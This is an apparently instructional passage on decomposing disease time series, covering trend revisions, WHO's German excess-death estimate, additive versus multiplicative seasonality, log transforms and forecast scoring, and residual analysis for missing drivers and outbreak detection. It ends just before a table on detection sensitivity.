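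Suppose an adjusted series has been flat and the latest month is 100 cases higher. This could be a one-month spike, or the level could have risen permanently. The table shows how the estimated trend for that month, in cases above the old level, changes as more data arrive.

| Later months available | If it was a spike | If the rise lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 37 |
| 1 | 28 | 52 |
| 2 | 24 | 59 |
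| 3 | 22 | 61 |
| 6 | 22 | 61 |

The first estimate has to be the same in both columns because the data are the same. It is too high for a spike and too low for a lasting rise. Here most of the revision happens within two or three months, but the estimate would take longer to settle if the smoother had a longer window.

Forecasting the missing months, as X-13ARIMA-SEATS does, usually makes the revisions smaller. It can't remove them, because they depend on how wrong the forecasts were. Late reports can also raise disease counts for the most recent weeks after the first estimate.

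Uncertainty in the latest trend matters little for describing the past decade but a great deal for forecasting. The STL forecasting tool in statsmodels removes the season, forecasts the adjusted series with a separate model, and adds back the last year's seasonal values. Whatever model it uses, the forecast starts from the newest part of the series, so the trend values that influence it most are also those based on the least evidence. If the latest trend is 10 cases too high and its slope is 2 cases a month too steep, a straight-line forecast for the same month next year will be 34 cases too high.

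### Germany's excess deaths

An error of this kind caused a public dispute in 2022. Excess deaths are the deaths that occurred minus the deaths a baseline predicts for the same period. In May of that year, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The estimate from the World Mortality Dataset, an independent collection of national death counts, was 85,123.

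To build its baseline, WHO fitted a yearly trend and a seasonal pattern to data from before the pandemic (2015 to 2019 for most countries) and extended both into 2020 and 2021. The trend was a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend where the data bend. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) traces the German error to two causes.

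One problem was in the data, because WHO had scaled up Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018 but not for 2019, which made deaths appear to dip in 2019. WHO increases a country's counts when it believes that registration is incomplete, but Germany registers deaths very reliably, so the increase was unnecessary.

The other was the spline, which followed the dip downwards. Extending it into 2020 and 2021 made the expected deaths too low. WHO went back to the unadjusted counts and replaced the spline with a straight-line trend. The estimate fell to 122,000, with a 95% interval of 101,000 to 143,000.

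The correction of 73,000 deaths over two years was 37% of the original excess but less than 4% of all deaths, since Germany has roughly a million deaths a year. The excess is a small difference between the death count and a large baseline, so a small percentage error in the trend causes a much larger percentage error in the excess.

WHO's first interval, 161,000 to 229,000, did not include the corrected figure. The interval covered the uncertainty in the fitted baseline but not the possibility that the adjustment or the type of trend was wrong.

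The evidence conflicts on how much each cause contributed. Msemburi and colleagues report that the spline and the straight line gave similar results with the unadjusted German data, which points to the data adjustment as the main trigger. But Ferenci later fitted a similar spline to unadjusted German deaths from 2015 to 2019 and found that it still turned downwards, while the yearly points suggested a steady rise. The two versions differ in details such as how they represent time, and a spline fitted to five years is sensitive to such details.

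Part of the dip was also real. Science Media Center's *Global excess mortality due to COVID-19* (2022) mentions a severe influenza wave in 2018 and rather few deaths in 2019. In the same report, the demographer Jonas Schöley, who had criticised the German figure, said WHO's model was occasionally "too strongly guided by what happened in 2019".

Sweden had a similar problem with the opposite result. Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022) report in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that WHO had scaled up the Swedish count for 2019 and applied the same adjustment to the pandemic years. Removing the adjustment and using a straight line raised the estimate of excess deaths from 11,300 to 13,400.

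The statistician Christoph Rothe told the Science Media Center that 122,000 was still well above the Federal Statistical Office's estimate of about 70,000 and another group's estimate of about 35,000. WHO's dataset later gave 101,505, according to *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*. *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) compares six methods, whose results for Germany range from 24.6 to 1,220.5 excess deaths per million people per year, or about 4,000 to 203,000 deaths in a population of 83 million over two years. Since German death registration is so good, most of the disagreement must come from the baselines.

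### Ferenci's simulation

Nobody can know from real data how many people would have died without the pandemic, so Ferenci simulated weekly deaths for 2000 to 2023, for which this number was known. The simulated series had a smooth curved trend, a yearly wave, and random peaks from influenza in winter and heat in summer, all tuned to resemble German data. Each year had a 45% chance of a winter peak and a 40% chance of a summer peak.

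These parts add on the log scale, so they multiply the number of deaths. A winter peak of 0.33 on that scale raises deaths by 39%, whatever the number of deaths would otherwise be. The fitted baselines used the log scale too.

Ferenci fitted four types of baseline to the years up to 2019, compared their predictions for 2020 to 2023 with the simulated deaths, and repeated this 1,000 times. The baselines were an average of past years, a straight line, a spline like WHO's, and a spline method by Acosta and Irizarry that switches to a straight line when it has less than seven years of data. Ferenci also varied the first year of the fit, the flexibility of the splines and the shape of the true trend.

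The average did worst in almost every setting because it ignores the trend. It did well only when the true level was constant. The straight line was often as good as the splines, but its predictions depended heavily on the starting year. Starting early made them stable but biased, since the true trend was curved, while starting later reduced the bias but made them more erratic.

Among the splines, the stiffest predicted best. WHO's type of spline was acceptable only when its basis dimension, which limits how much the curve can bend, was 5 or less and it had more history than 2015 to 2019. The software's default is 10, and Ferenci thinks WHO probably used it. With suitable settings, WHO's method did slightly better on long histories and Acosta and Irizarry's did slightly better on short ones. Acosta and Irizarry's method also depended much less on the starting year.

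Ferenci concludes that splines are not inherently unsuitable, and that no single method or setting is best for every series. The simulation design favours stiff trends because every simulated trend was a constant, a line or a smooth quadratic curve, so a bend in the last year of the fit was nearly always noise. National mortality probably follows such smooth trends in normal times, but the level of an infectious disease can change direction within months, and a stiff trend would then miss a real change.

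Ferenci advises plotting the baseline and its extension next to the historical data before using the baseline. For Germany, the plot shows expected deaths starting to fall after years of increase, and a quick look at it would probably have revealed the problem before WHO published its figure.

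## When should the parts be multiplied instead of added?

In Ferenci's simulation, a winter influenza peak raised deaths by a percentage. Additive decomposition makes a different assumption, that the season adds or removes the same number of cases whether the disease is common or rare. Multiplicative decomposition uses percentages and writes the data as

y(t) = T(t) × S(t) × R(t)

The trend is still in cases per month, but the season and the residual are now unitless factors that vary around 1. A seasonal factor of 1.6 means the month usually has 60% more cases than the trend. A residual factor of 0.9 means a month had 10% fewer cases than the trend and season together imply. Seasonal adjustment now means dividing the series by S(t) instead of subtracting S(t) from it.

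Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log y(t) = log T(t) + log S(t) + log R(t)

An analyst can take logs of the counts, apply any additive method, and take exponentials of the results. This is how to get a multiplicative decomposition from STL, which produces only additive ones.

The trend from logged data is usually a little lower than the average number of cases. Suppose monthly cases alternate between 40 and 160. Their ordinary mean is 100, which gives seasonal factors of 0.4 and 1.6. The mean of the logs corresponds to √(40 × 160) = 80 cases, which gives factors of 0.5 and 2. Both versions reproduce the data exactly, but only the first trend is the average monthly count.

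### What happens when the level changes

Suppose a disease has a level of 200 cases a month and a seasonal low of 80. The additive seasonal value for the low month is −120, and the multiplicative factor is 0.4. A vaccine then brings the level down to 80. For the low month, the additive model now predicts 80 − 120 = −40 cases, which is impossible, while the multiplicative model predicts 80 × 0.4 = 32.

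Replacing the −40 with zero would not solve the problem, because the negative number is only the most obvious error. If seasonal swings are proportional to the level, the additive forecast is wrong all year. For example, if the old peak was 320 cases, the additive model adds 120 to the new level of 80 and predicts a peak of 200, while the multiplicative model predicts 128.

According to OTexts, the usual rule is to add the parts when the seasonal swings and the variation around the trend stay the same size as the level of the series changes, and to multiply them when the swings and variation grow in proportion to the level. Nau says in *Slides on forecasting with inflation seasonal adjustment and Winters model* that most natural seasonal patterns are multiplicative.

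Additive and multiplicative decompositions give similar results when the level of the series hardly changes. T × S equals T + T(S − 1), and if T is nearly constant, the seasonal term T(S − 1) is nearly a fixed number of cases at a given time of year. Boudou and colleagues gave no reason for decomposing Irish cryptosporidiosis additively, but they describe its incidence as fairly steady, at 11.0 per 100,000 in 2004 and 13.2 in 2018, so they probably lost little by it. STL also helps when the level drifts slowly, because it lets the seasonal component change over time, but that component can't change fast enough when the level halves in a year or two.

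### Why transmission favours multiplication

In the epidemic equation, a higher transmission rate adds more cases when there are more to begin with. The effect also compounds from one generation of cases to the next. If the transmission rate is 10% higher for six generations, there will be 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77 times as many cases at the end as there would have been otherwise.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, write this growth as

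y(t) = y(0) × exp(r × t)

where r is the average growth rate between time 0 and time t. Taking logs gives log y(t) = log y(0) + r × t, so anything that adds to the growth rate adds to the log of the count. Suppose that weather and school terms raise and lower the growth rate by the same amounts every year, and that these changes cancel out over twelve months. The seasonal factors then repeat exactly, at any level of disease.

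Multiplying the parts works less well for large epidemics. They leave fewer people susceptible, so growth slows sooner than in a small epidemic, and the seasonal factors in a bad year differ from those in a mild one.

### Cases that do not come from local transmission

Addition suits cases that arrive at a rate unrelated to local spread. In 2018, 43 of Ireland's 629 cryptosporidiosis cases were in people who had travelled abroad. Halving transmission within Ireland would not have changed that number much. When the records give the source of infection, the best solution is to decompose travel-related cases separately, as Boudou and colleagues did.

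The choice between adding and multiplying is less clear for infections that people catch from animals. People get hemorrhagic fever with renal syndrome, a viral disease, mainly from rodent droppings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Epidemiological Characteristics and Incidence Trends of Hemorrhagic Fever With Renal Syndrome* that there is no conclusive evidence of spread between people, so human cases do not compound. But the virus does spread among rodents, and the number of human cases should still depend roughly on a product, the number of contacts with rodents times the share of rodents that carry the virus.

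Duan and colleagues say that multiplicative models are more common for infectious diseases because fluctuations tend to grow with the size of the epidemic. They chose multiplicative seasonality for at least one of their models of hemorrhagic fever in Shandong Province. *Improving the precision of modeling the incidence of hemorrhagic fever* used an additive model for the same disease across mainland China.

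Many series combine local spread with a steady background. Suppose local cases average 100 a month with seasonal factors between 0.4 and 1.6, and 10 imported cases arrive every month. The total runs from 50 to 170, so the peak is 3.4 times the low. If local cases fall to an average of 20, the total runs from 18 to 42, and the peak is 2.3 times the low. The seasonal swing shrinks both in cases and as a ratio, so neither a purely additive nor a purely multiplicative model fits.

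*Space–time clusters and co-occurrence of Plasmodium vivax and Plasmodium falciparum malaria* (Maiti and Roy, 2024) applied additive STL to the logs of monthly malaria cases in West Bengal from April 2011 to March 2021. The seasonal swing narrowed over time for both parasites. A fall in the overall level would not by itself narrow the swing on a log scale, so the monsoon peak must have become smaller relative to the rest of the year. Imported cases are one possible reason, since the state borders Bangladesh and several Indian states with a lot of malaria. Control measures that work best during the monsoon would have the same effect.

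### Between adding and multiplying

The square root is a compromise between raw counts and logs, and Hafen and colleagues used it for their Indiana data. It suits counts of independent events that vary only by chance. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10, and one that averages 400 has a standard deviation of 20. The square roots of both counts have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

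Here is the seasonal low from the earlier example, with the parts added on each of the three scales. All three match the data at a level of 200.

| Scale on which the parts add | Low at level 400 | Low at level 200 | Low at level 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 280 | 80 | −40 |
| Square roots | 219 | 80 | 14 |
| Logs | 160 | 80 | 32 |

The square-root version also fails below a level of 27, where the predicted square root is negative and squaring it gives a positive count that looks plausible but is meaningless.

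The Box–Cox transformation includes all three scales:

w = (y^λ − 1) / λ, or log y when λ = 0

Setting λ = 1 leaves the shape of the data unchanged, and λ = 0.5 amounts to a square root transformation. *Transformations and adjustments* recommends a simple value of λ because it is easier to explain. The choice of λ has fairly little effect on forecasts but can change prediction intervals a lot.

Two of the later inventors of STL had already automated the choice of a power. Cleveland, Dunn and Terpenning (1978), in *SABL*, tried seven powers from −1.5 to 1.5, with the log standing in for a power of zero. For each one, they fitted a mixed model to the transformed data:

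T + S + c × (S − mean of S) × (T − mean of T) + R

The model is additive when c = 0. If the seasonal values average zero and c is 1 divided by the mean trend, the seasonal part becomes S × T / (mean of T), which is proportional to the trend. The procedure uses the power transformation for which the product term explains the least, because the seasonal part then depends least on the trend. For US manufacturing shipments, this was the log.

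### Months with no cases

Counts of zero have no logarithm, which is a common problem with rare diseases and small districts. The usual fix is to add a constant, most often 1, before taking logs. Bosse and colleagues give a rule of thumb that adding a constant a makes little difference to counts above 5a and a negligible difference to counts above 50a.

A very small constant is no safer than a larger one, because it exaggerates the step from 0 cases to 1. With log(1 + y), that step is 0.69, the same as a doubling. With log(0.001 + y), it is 6.9, as large as a thousandfold increase, so a single case in a quiet month would dominate the fit.

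Eurostat's *ESS guidelines on seasonal adjustment* warn that seasonal adjustment programs automatically switch to the additive form for any series with zeros or negative values. The guidelines recommend investigating such series, for example by adding a constant and then testing which form suits the data.

Another option is the pseudo-additive form, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Time Series Analysis* recommends when the swings grow with the level but some values are close to zero:

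y(t) = T(t) × [S(t) + R(t) − 1]

The bureau's example is cereal crops, which have almost no production in one quarter of the year. Winter viruses similarly cause almost no cases in summer. Suppose the trend is 50 cases and the summer factor is 0.1, so 5 cases would be normal. If an outbreak at a holiday camp adds 10, the multiplicative residual is 15/5 = 3 and the seasonally adjusted count is 15/0.1 = 150, which looks like a major epidemic. In the pseudo-additive form, the residual is 1.2 and the adjusted count is 60. Ten extra cases in a winter month with a factor of 2 would give the same values.

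Count regression with a log link avoids the problem in another way. It assumes that each count varies randomly around an expected value μ(t), and that

log μ(t) = trend + season

The model takes the log of the expected count, which is always positive, so the observed count can be zero. The analyst also chooses how the random variation grows with the mean, μ. A Poisson model sets the variance equal to μ, while a negative binomial model sets it to μ + μ²/θ, where a smaller θ means more variation. With θ = 10, the negative binomial standard deviation is about 45% of the mean when the mean is 10 and 32% when it is 1,000. The Poisson standard deviation is about 32% of the mean when the mean is 10 but only 3% when it is 1,000, which is too small for most epidemic data. For small counts, this kind of regression is usually a better choice than adding 1 and taking logs.

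### Converting a log forecast back to cases

If an analyst forecasts the log of the count and takes the exponential, the result is usually the median of the possible outcomes, which is lower than the mean. Suppose the forecast is 100 and the count is equally likely to be half or double that. The two errors are the same size on the log scale, but the mean of 50 and 200 is 125.

The documentation for fable, a forecasting package for R, gives a general correction based on the curvature of the transformation. For logs it becomes

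mean ≈ median × (1 + σ²/2)

where σ² is the variance of the forecast on the log scale. With a median of 100 and σ = 0.5, the mean is about 112.5. If the log errors follow a normal distribution, the exact factor is exp(σ²/2), which gives 113.3. The approximation gets worse as the uncertainty grows: with σ = 1, it gives 150 instead of 165.

The median is a sensible forecast for one place, since it minimises the expected absolute error. But R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) points out that medians do not add up across the levels of a hierarchy, such as districts within a region, while means do. Ten districts that each have a median of 100 cases and σ = 0.5 have an expected total of about 1,133 cases, but a hospital planner who added the medians would prepare for 1,000.

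Software differs in whether it returns the mean or the median when converting forecasts back to the original scale. The fable package returns means automatically, while the function in R Documentation's *Box Cox Transformation* returns medians unless the user asks for the bias adjustment. Count regression with a log link needs no correction, because the exponential of its fitted value is already the mean.

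### Checking which form fits

One way to check is to use a spreadsheet to plot each year's difference between the usual peak and low months against its mean monthly count. If the mean falls from 200 to 80 cases and the difference stays at 240, the seasonal effect is additive. If the difference falls in proportion to the mean, to 96, the effect is multiplicative.

Real data often fall between the additive and multiplicative cases, and the slope of log(difference) against log(mean) shows roughly where. A slope of 0 favours raw counts, 0.5 favours square roots and 1 favours logs. In Box–Cox terms, λ is about 1 minus the slope. An epidemic in the peak season raises both the mean and the difference for that year, which can make an additive season look multiplicative, so the calculation is worth repeating without the epidemic years.

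The residuals from an additive decomposition need the same check, which means grouping the months by trend value and comparing the spread of the residuals in each group. The result can differ from the one for the season, because the seasonal swing may be proportional to the level while the noise grows only with the square root of the level, as Poisson noise does. Taking logs would then make the seasonal swing constant but exaggerate the noise in months with few cases. Count regression would be preferable because it treats the season and the noise separately.

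The most convincing check is to leave out the last few years, forecast them with both forms, convert the forecasts back to cases and compare the errors. The conversion is necessary because an error of 0.3 on the log scale is not comparable with an error of 30 cases. Values of the Akaike information criterion, a common score for choosing between models, are also not comparable between logged and raw data without a correction for the change of scale.

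Eurostat prefers that analysts look at a graph of the series first, then use an automatic choice based on such criteria. It advises against a fixed rule, such as multiplying whenever all the values are positive. The Australian Bureau of Statistics tries several forms and keeps the one with the most stable seasonal component.

### How the scoring scale can change the winner

Suppose the true counts are 20 in a quiet month and 1,000 in a peak month. Forecaster A predicts 40 and 950, and forecaster B predicts 22 and 850. A's errors add up to 70 cases and B's to 152, so A does better because it was closer in the peak month. On the log scale, which measures relative error, A's errors add up to 0.74 and B's to 0.26, so B does better because A predicted twice the true count in the quiet month.

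Bosse and colleagues argue for scoring epidemic forecasts on the log scale as well as the natural one. For a forecast made t weeks ahead, the absolute error on the log scale equals t times the error in the average growth rate. If the true count is 200, forecasts of 100 and 400 are equally wrong about growth, but on the natural scale the forecast of 400 has twice the error. Scoring on the natural scale therefore favours forecasters who underestimate growth.

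They tested this on seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. They used the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give probabilities for a range of outcomes. Before taking logs, they added 1 to every count.

For any single forecast, the models ranked in mostly similar order on the two scales, but the overall rankings changed considerably. Scoring on the natural scale heavily penalised models that kept predicting growth after a peak, and scoring on the log scale gave more weight to missing the start of a rise. One model that tended to overshoot did better on the log scale. The hub's simple baseline did worse on the log scale, partly because its prediction ranges often included zero, which makes them extremely wide in relative terms. The hub's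 ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, came first on both scales.

The ensemble's scores grew with the predicted count raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the target and how far ahead the forecast was. The log transform would fully remove the effect of size if the power were 1, so it slightly overcorrected here, but it worked better than the square root.

The best scale depends on the purpose. Bosse and colleagues cite an argument by Bracher and colleagues that large outbreaks should get more weight because they matter most for public health. A hospital short of beds needs to know the error in number of patients, whereas a team watching for the next wave cares more about the growth rate while counts are still low. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, which evaluated COVID-19 projections for England, included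 scores on the log scale.

One has to transform the forecasts and the data before calculating the score, because taking the log of the finished score rewards overconfidence. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecast with a spread of 0.9 got the best score when the true spread was 1.

### When published studies chose poorly

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A descriptive analysis of the Spatio-temporal distribution of intestinal infectious diseases*, used the additive form for six groups of diseases in China from 2006 to 2016. This is hard to defend for hand, foot and mouth disease, because its incidence in Guangdong ranged from 0.73 to 403.50 per 100,000, and most other provinces also had a minimum below 2. A fixed seasonal swing in cases could not fit both ends of such a range, so it would leave a yearly wave in the remainder. Mao and colleagues mention "a 12-month stochastic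 variance" in the remainder, which may be this wave.

The researchers say they chose between the additive and multiplicative forms using Holt-Winters filtering, which updates the level, slope and season after each observation, and a Ljung–Box test. The Ljung–Box test checks for autocorrelation in the residuals but does not directly test whether the seasonal swing grows with the level, which a plot would have shown.

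*Forecasting the incidence of acute haemorrhagic conjunctivitis in Chongqing* compared how well three versions of Holt-Winters predicted the 2018 incidence of this contagious eye infection. The average percentage error was 19% for the multiplicative version, 76% for the additive version and 72% for the additive version on logged data. The first two figures fit the argument for multiplication, but the third is surprising because adding on the log scale also lets the seasonal swings grow with the level.

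Much of the difference between the versions may come from how they extrapolate the trend. The multiplicative version extends the level along a straight line, while a straight line on the log scale means constant percentage growth, which can produce large forecast errors over twelve months. If the trend does explain much of the difference, the comparison is weaker evidence about the season.

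## What can the residual show about a missing cause?

Additive and multiplicative decomposition use only the counts and the calendar. Neither includes the drivers of a disease, meaning causes such as weather, immunity or school terms that change its incidence. These drivers still affect the counts, so their effects end up in the trend, the season or the residual.

### Where the effect of a driver goes

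Take monthly temperature as the missing driver. Its value is the sum of three things:

x(t) = N(t) + L(t) + A(t)

N(t) is the normal temperature for the calendar month, L(t) is the slow change over the years, and A(t) is the anomaly, the departure from normal for the time of year. If each extra degree changes the count by β cases, the total effect of temperature is βN(t) + βL(t) + βA(t).

Suppose each extra degree lowers the count by 5 cases, so β = −5, and July is normally 14 degrees warmer than January. Temperature then makes the January count 70 cases higher than the July count. This difference recurs every year, so it becomes part of the seasonal component. If the climate warms by one degree over two decades, the trend falls by 5 cases. A January that is 2 degrees colder than normal adds 10 cases, which go mainly into the residual, though some end up in the trend and seasonal components,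 as most of the outbreak did in the twelve-quarter example.

Temperature could therefore be the main cause of a winter peak and still have little effect on the residual. The seasonal component can't show that temperature causes the peak either, because school terms, humidity and time spent indoors follow the same yearly cycle.

A driver that changes slowly may leave almost nothing in the residual. In *Alternative adjustment for seasonality and long-term time-trend in time-series analysis*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied long-term exposure to PM10, a measure of particle pollution, in Seoul from 2002 to 2013. They averaged the pollution over a year at a time and fitted a smooth curve of time to that average, with about four adjustable parameters per year. The curve explained 99.3% of the variance, and subtracting it reduced the standard deviation from 8.4 to about 0.7 micrograms per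 cubic metre. Removing such a curve from a series of deaths would also remove most of the long-term effect of pollution, and Kim and colleagues warn that this biases the estimated effect towards zero.

### Why regressing the residual on raw temperature fails

An analyst who suspects that temperature is the missing cause might check whether the residual is related to recorded temperatures. An invented four-month example shows the problem with this approach. The data have no trend or random noise, and each additional degree reduces the number of cases by exactly 5.

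| Month | Temperature | Normal | Anomaly | Residual (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold January | 3 | 5 | −2 | +10 |
| Mild January | 7 | 5 | +2 | −10 |
| Cool July | 17 | 19 | −2 | +10 |
| Warm July | 21 | 19 | +2 | −10 |

The normal temperatures have a variance of 49 and the anomalies a variance of 4. A regression of the residual on raw temperature has the slope

−5 × 4 / (49 + 4) ≈ −0.38

The true effect is about thirteen times as large. The mild January and the warm July have the same residual although their temperatures differ by 14 degrees, because the decomposition has removed the effect of that difference from the cases. The raw temperatures still include the difference, so they explain only about 8% of the variance of the residual here, even though temperature is its only cause.

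The same mistake is common in accounting research, where people regress a quantity on one set of variables and then use the residual as the outcome in a second regression. *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* (Chen, Hribar and Melessa, 2018) shows that the usual version of this procedure gives biased coefficients and standard errors. The bias can hide real effects or produce false ones, and its size depends on how strongly the explanatory variables are correlated.

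Using raw data for both series can cause the opposite error. Suppose school terms add 21 cases to each January in the table and subtract 21 from each July. A regression of the raw counts on raw temperature then gives −7.8 cases per degree, because the temperature coefficient also includes the effect of school terms.

Failing to adjust for season and trend can reverse an estimated association. *Time series regression studies in environmental epidemiology* (Bhaskaran, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2013) relates daily deaths in London from 2002 to 2006 to ozone, which is highest in summer, when deaths are lowest. Without any adjustment, an extra 10 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre was associated with 0.9% fewer deaths. After adjustment for season and trend, the same increase was associated with 0.7% more.

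### Removing trend and season from both series

The remedy is to remove the trend and season from temperature too, then regress the residual cases on the residual temperatures. The table lists these temperatures in the anomaly column, and using them gives exactly −5.

The justification is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which statisticians have known since Yule's work in 1907. For this problem, it concerns two ways of estimating the temperature effect by least squares:

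1. Regress the counts on the trend terms, the calendar months and temperature, all at once.
2. Regress the counts on the trend terms and calendar months and keep the residuals. Do the same for temperature. Then regress the first set of residuals on the second.

Both give the same temperature coefficient. Ding (2020) stresses in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* that this equality is pure linear algebra, so it needs no assumptions about how the data arose. The equality doesn't guarantee that the coefficient measures a causal effect.

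The adjustment to temperature is the essential one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that once the other variables are removed from the predictor, removing them from the outcome too does not change the coefficient. Regressing raw counts on temperature anomalies would still give −5, while regressing residual counts on raw temperatures gives −0.38. Adjusting the counts as well matters for the standard error, because seasonal variation would otherwise be left unexplained.

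Even with both adjustments, the second regression slightly understates the standard error because it doesn't count the parameters estimated in the first step. With ten years of monthly data, twelve calendar-month values and a straight-line trend take 13 parameters, so by Ding's formula the usual standard error should be about 6% larger than the one from the second regression. Lovell (1963), in *Seasonal Adjustment of Economic Time Series and Multiple Regression*, had already warned that using adjusted data tends to overstate significance, and suggested a correction.

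The one-step regression avoids this, so the main reason to use two steps is convenience. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) gives an example with 61 years of data on many countries, where the trends and other controls need 733 parameters. Removing the trends and controls once saves a lot of computing when the analysis repeats the regression thousands of times.

### What the remedy assumes

The theorem applies to least-squares regression, and the −5 is meaningful only if the effect is roughly linear. If an extra degree removes 10 cases in January and none in July, the regression on anomalies still gives −5, which is wrong for both months. If the seasonality is multiplicative, the analyst should use the logs of the counts, so that the coefficient describes a percentage change per degree.

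Both series also need the same adjustment. In *Seasonal Adjustment and Multiple Time Series Analysis*, Wallis (1978) explains that adjusting them differently distorts the estimated relationship, including its delays. In the twelve-quarter example, only 9 of the outbreak's 24 extra cases stayed in the residual. If a cold spell had caused all 24, and the analyst measured its anomaly against a thirty-year climate average, they would compare the full anomaly with only 9 cases and estimate less than half the true effect. Decomposing temperature in the same way would shrink the anomaly by the same proportion as the cases.

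The theorem covers least-squares regression on fixed terms, so it doesn't strictly apply to STL. But if both series are decomposed with the same windows and no robust weights, STL takes the same weighted sums of the observations in each, and a linear effect remains in the residuals. The robust option downweights different months in the two series, so the weighted sums no longer match.

If temperature were the only seasonal cause of the disease, Wallis's argument implies that the raw data would give a more precise estimate than data with the season removed. In the example, removing the season reduces the variance of temperature from 53 to 4, which makes the standard error about 3.6 times as large for the same noise. For infections, though, it is rarely safe to assume that only one cause is seasonal.

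The choice of smoother can matter even more. *Time series smoother for effect detection* (You, Lin and Young, 2018) studied daily deaths and air quality in Los Angeles from 2000 to 2012 and found that changing only the smoothness of the trend could produce significant positive or significant negative correlations from the same data. A stiff trend leaves seasonal variation in both series, while a very flexible one removes the short-term changes the analyst wants to study. The paper proposes estimating each day's trend from the days on either side, leaving a gap in the middle, so that a short event does not affect its own baseline.

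Other drivers may have anomalies at the same time. When Bhaskaran and colleagues added temperature to their London model, the increase in deaths associated with ozone shrank from 0.7% to 0.3%, with a 95% interval from −0.1% to 0.6%. Hot days tend to have more ozone, so much of the apparent ozone effect may have been an effect of heat. Removing the trend and season could not have corrected this error.

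### Testing the residual for leftover patterns

When analysts have no particular driver in mind, they usually check the residual for autocorrelation, its correlation with its own earlier values. If the residuals average zero, the autocorrelation at lag k is

r(k) = Σ R(t)R(t − k) / Σ R(t)²

An autocorrelation plot shows r(k) as a bar for each lag. For n independent residuals, about 95% of the bars should lie within ±1.96/√n, or ±0.18 for ten years of monthly data. Moreno-Montoya and Rodríguez-Villamizar (2026), in *Time series analysis in health research*, recommend these plots as the way to detect autocorrelation.

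The pattern of the bars can suggest where to look for a missing cause. Positive bars that shrink over the first few lags mean that high months follow high months, as in an epidemic or when the trend is too stiff. A positive bar at 12 months suggests leftover seasonality. The two-year cycle described earlier, in which March residuals alternate between +90 and −90, would give a negative bar at 12 months and a positive one at 24.

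The Ljung–Box test combines the first h bars into one number:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r(1)²/(n − 1) + r(2)²/(n − 2) + … + r(h)²/(n − h)]

If the residuals are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom. Suppose 120 residuals have autocorrelations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 at the first three lags. Q is then about 25.9, far above the 5% cut-off of 7.8, so these autocorrelations are unlikely to be due to chance.

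A statistically significant result may still be unimportant, or the decomposition may have caused it. With 3,000 daily residuals, a lag-1 autocorrelation of only 0.05 is significant in a one-lag test. Wallis notes that seasonal adjustment introduces small autocorrelations at non-seasonal lags. The chi-square cut-off is therefore only a rough guide for residuals from a smoother.

Real autocorrelation in the residual shows that the decomposition has missed something, but doesn't identify what. In infectious disease data, the missing cause may be contagion. Imai, Armstrong and colleagues (2015), in *Time series regression model for infectious disease and weather*, fitted standard regressions to weekly influenza in Tokyo and cholera in Dhaka. The residuals had lag-one autocorrelations of 0.88 for influenza and 0.63 for cholera. They argue that the main cause is probably transmission from one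 week's cases to the next, rather than an omitted risk factor. For influenza, adding the log of the previous week's count reduced the residual variance from 349 times that of a Poisson distribution to 48 times.

A residual with no autocorrelation can also contain the effect of a missing cause. If temperature anomalies are independent from month to month, a residual equal to −5 times the anomaly is too. It would normally pass the Ljung–Box test, even though temperature explains all of it. Detecting the connection would require comparing the residual with temperature.

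A flexible decomposition can also pass a residual check because it has absorbed the effect of a missing cause. Hafen and colleagues found no important autocorrelation in the residuals of daily respiratory counts from 30 emergency departments in Indiana. On the square-root scale, the residuals had a typical standard deviation of 0.54. Poisson variation alone would give 0.5, which accounts for about 86% of the variance and leaves little for missing causes to explain. But the seasonal component, with its 90-day window, had already absorbed whatever made one winter worse than another.

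### Explaining one large residual

The Irish cryptosporidiosis series has a residual of +56 sporadic cases in April 2016. Chance alone is a poor explanation because a Poisson count with a mean of 90, close to the average for all April cases, has a standard deviation of about 9.5. The excess appeared in both rural and urban areas, which fits a widespread cause better than one contaminated local supply. Many explanations remain, and an investigator could test each by looking for evidence outside the residual.

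| Possible explanation | What else to look for |
|---|---|
| Weather | Unusual temperature or rainfall that month or shortly before, and similar excesses after similar weather in other years |
| Immunity | Quiet years beforehand, or an excess mainly in age groups with little past infection |
| A new strain | A change in the types that laboratories identify |
| Changed testing | A rise in tests without a rise in the share that are positive |
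| Late reports | Low counts in earlier months, followed by a backlog of reports in one month |
| A poor trend estimate | Neighbouring residuals with the same sign, and an excess that shrinks when the trend window changes |

These explanations can also combine. A wet spring might account for 30 of the 56 cases and wider testing for another 20, but the residual would be the same if either had caused all 50. Late reporting more often affects the end of a series, where missing cases can produce negative residuals that disappear as reports arrive.

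### Detecting short outbreaks

The residual provides its strongest evidence when it is used for outbreak alarms, which only have to show that a count is too high to be normal, without identifying the cause. A two-week outbreak is too short for a smooth trend or seasonal component to absorb much of it, so most of it remains in the residual.

Hafen and colleagues' test with artificial outbreaks used 1,004 days of counts from three departments, which averaged about 9, 17 and 24 respiratory patients a day. They created outbreaks of three sizes for each department, setting the expected number of extra patients on the peak day to 1, 1.5 or 2 times the standard deviation of the residual counts. The largest outbreak at the smallest department had 76 patients in total.

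This gave nine scenarios, each with 625 outbreaks that started on successive days. An outbreak counted as detected only if the method raised an alarm by day 14. The table gives each method's sensitivity (the percentage of outbreaks it detected) at a 3% false alarm rate.

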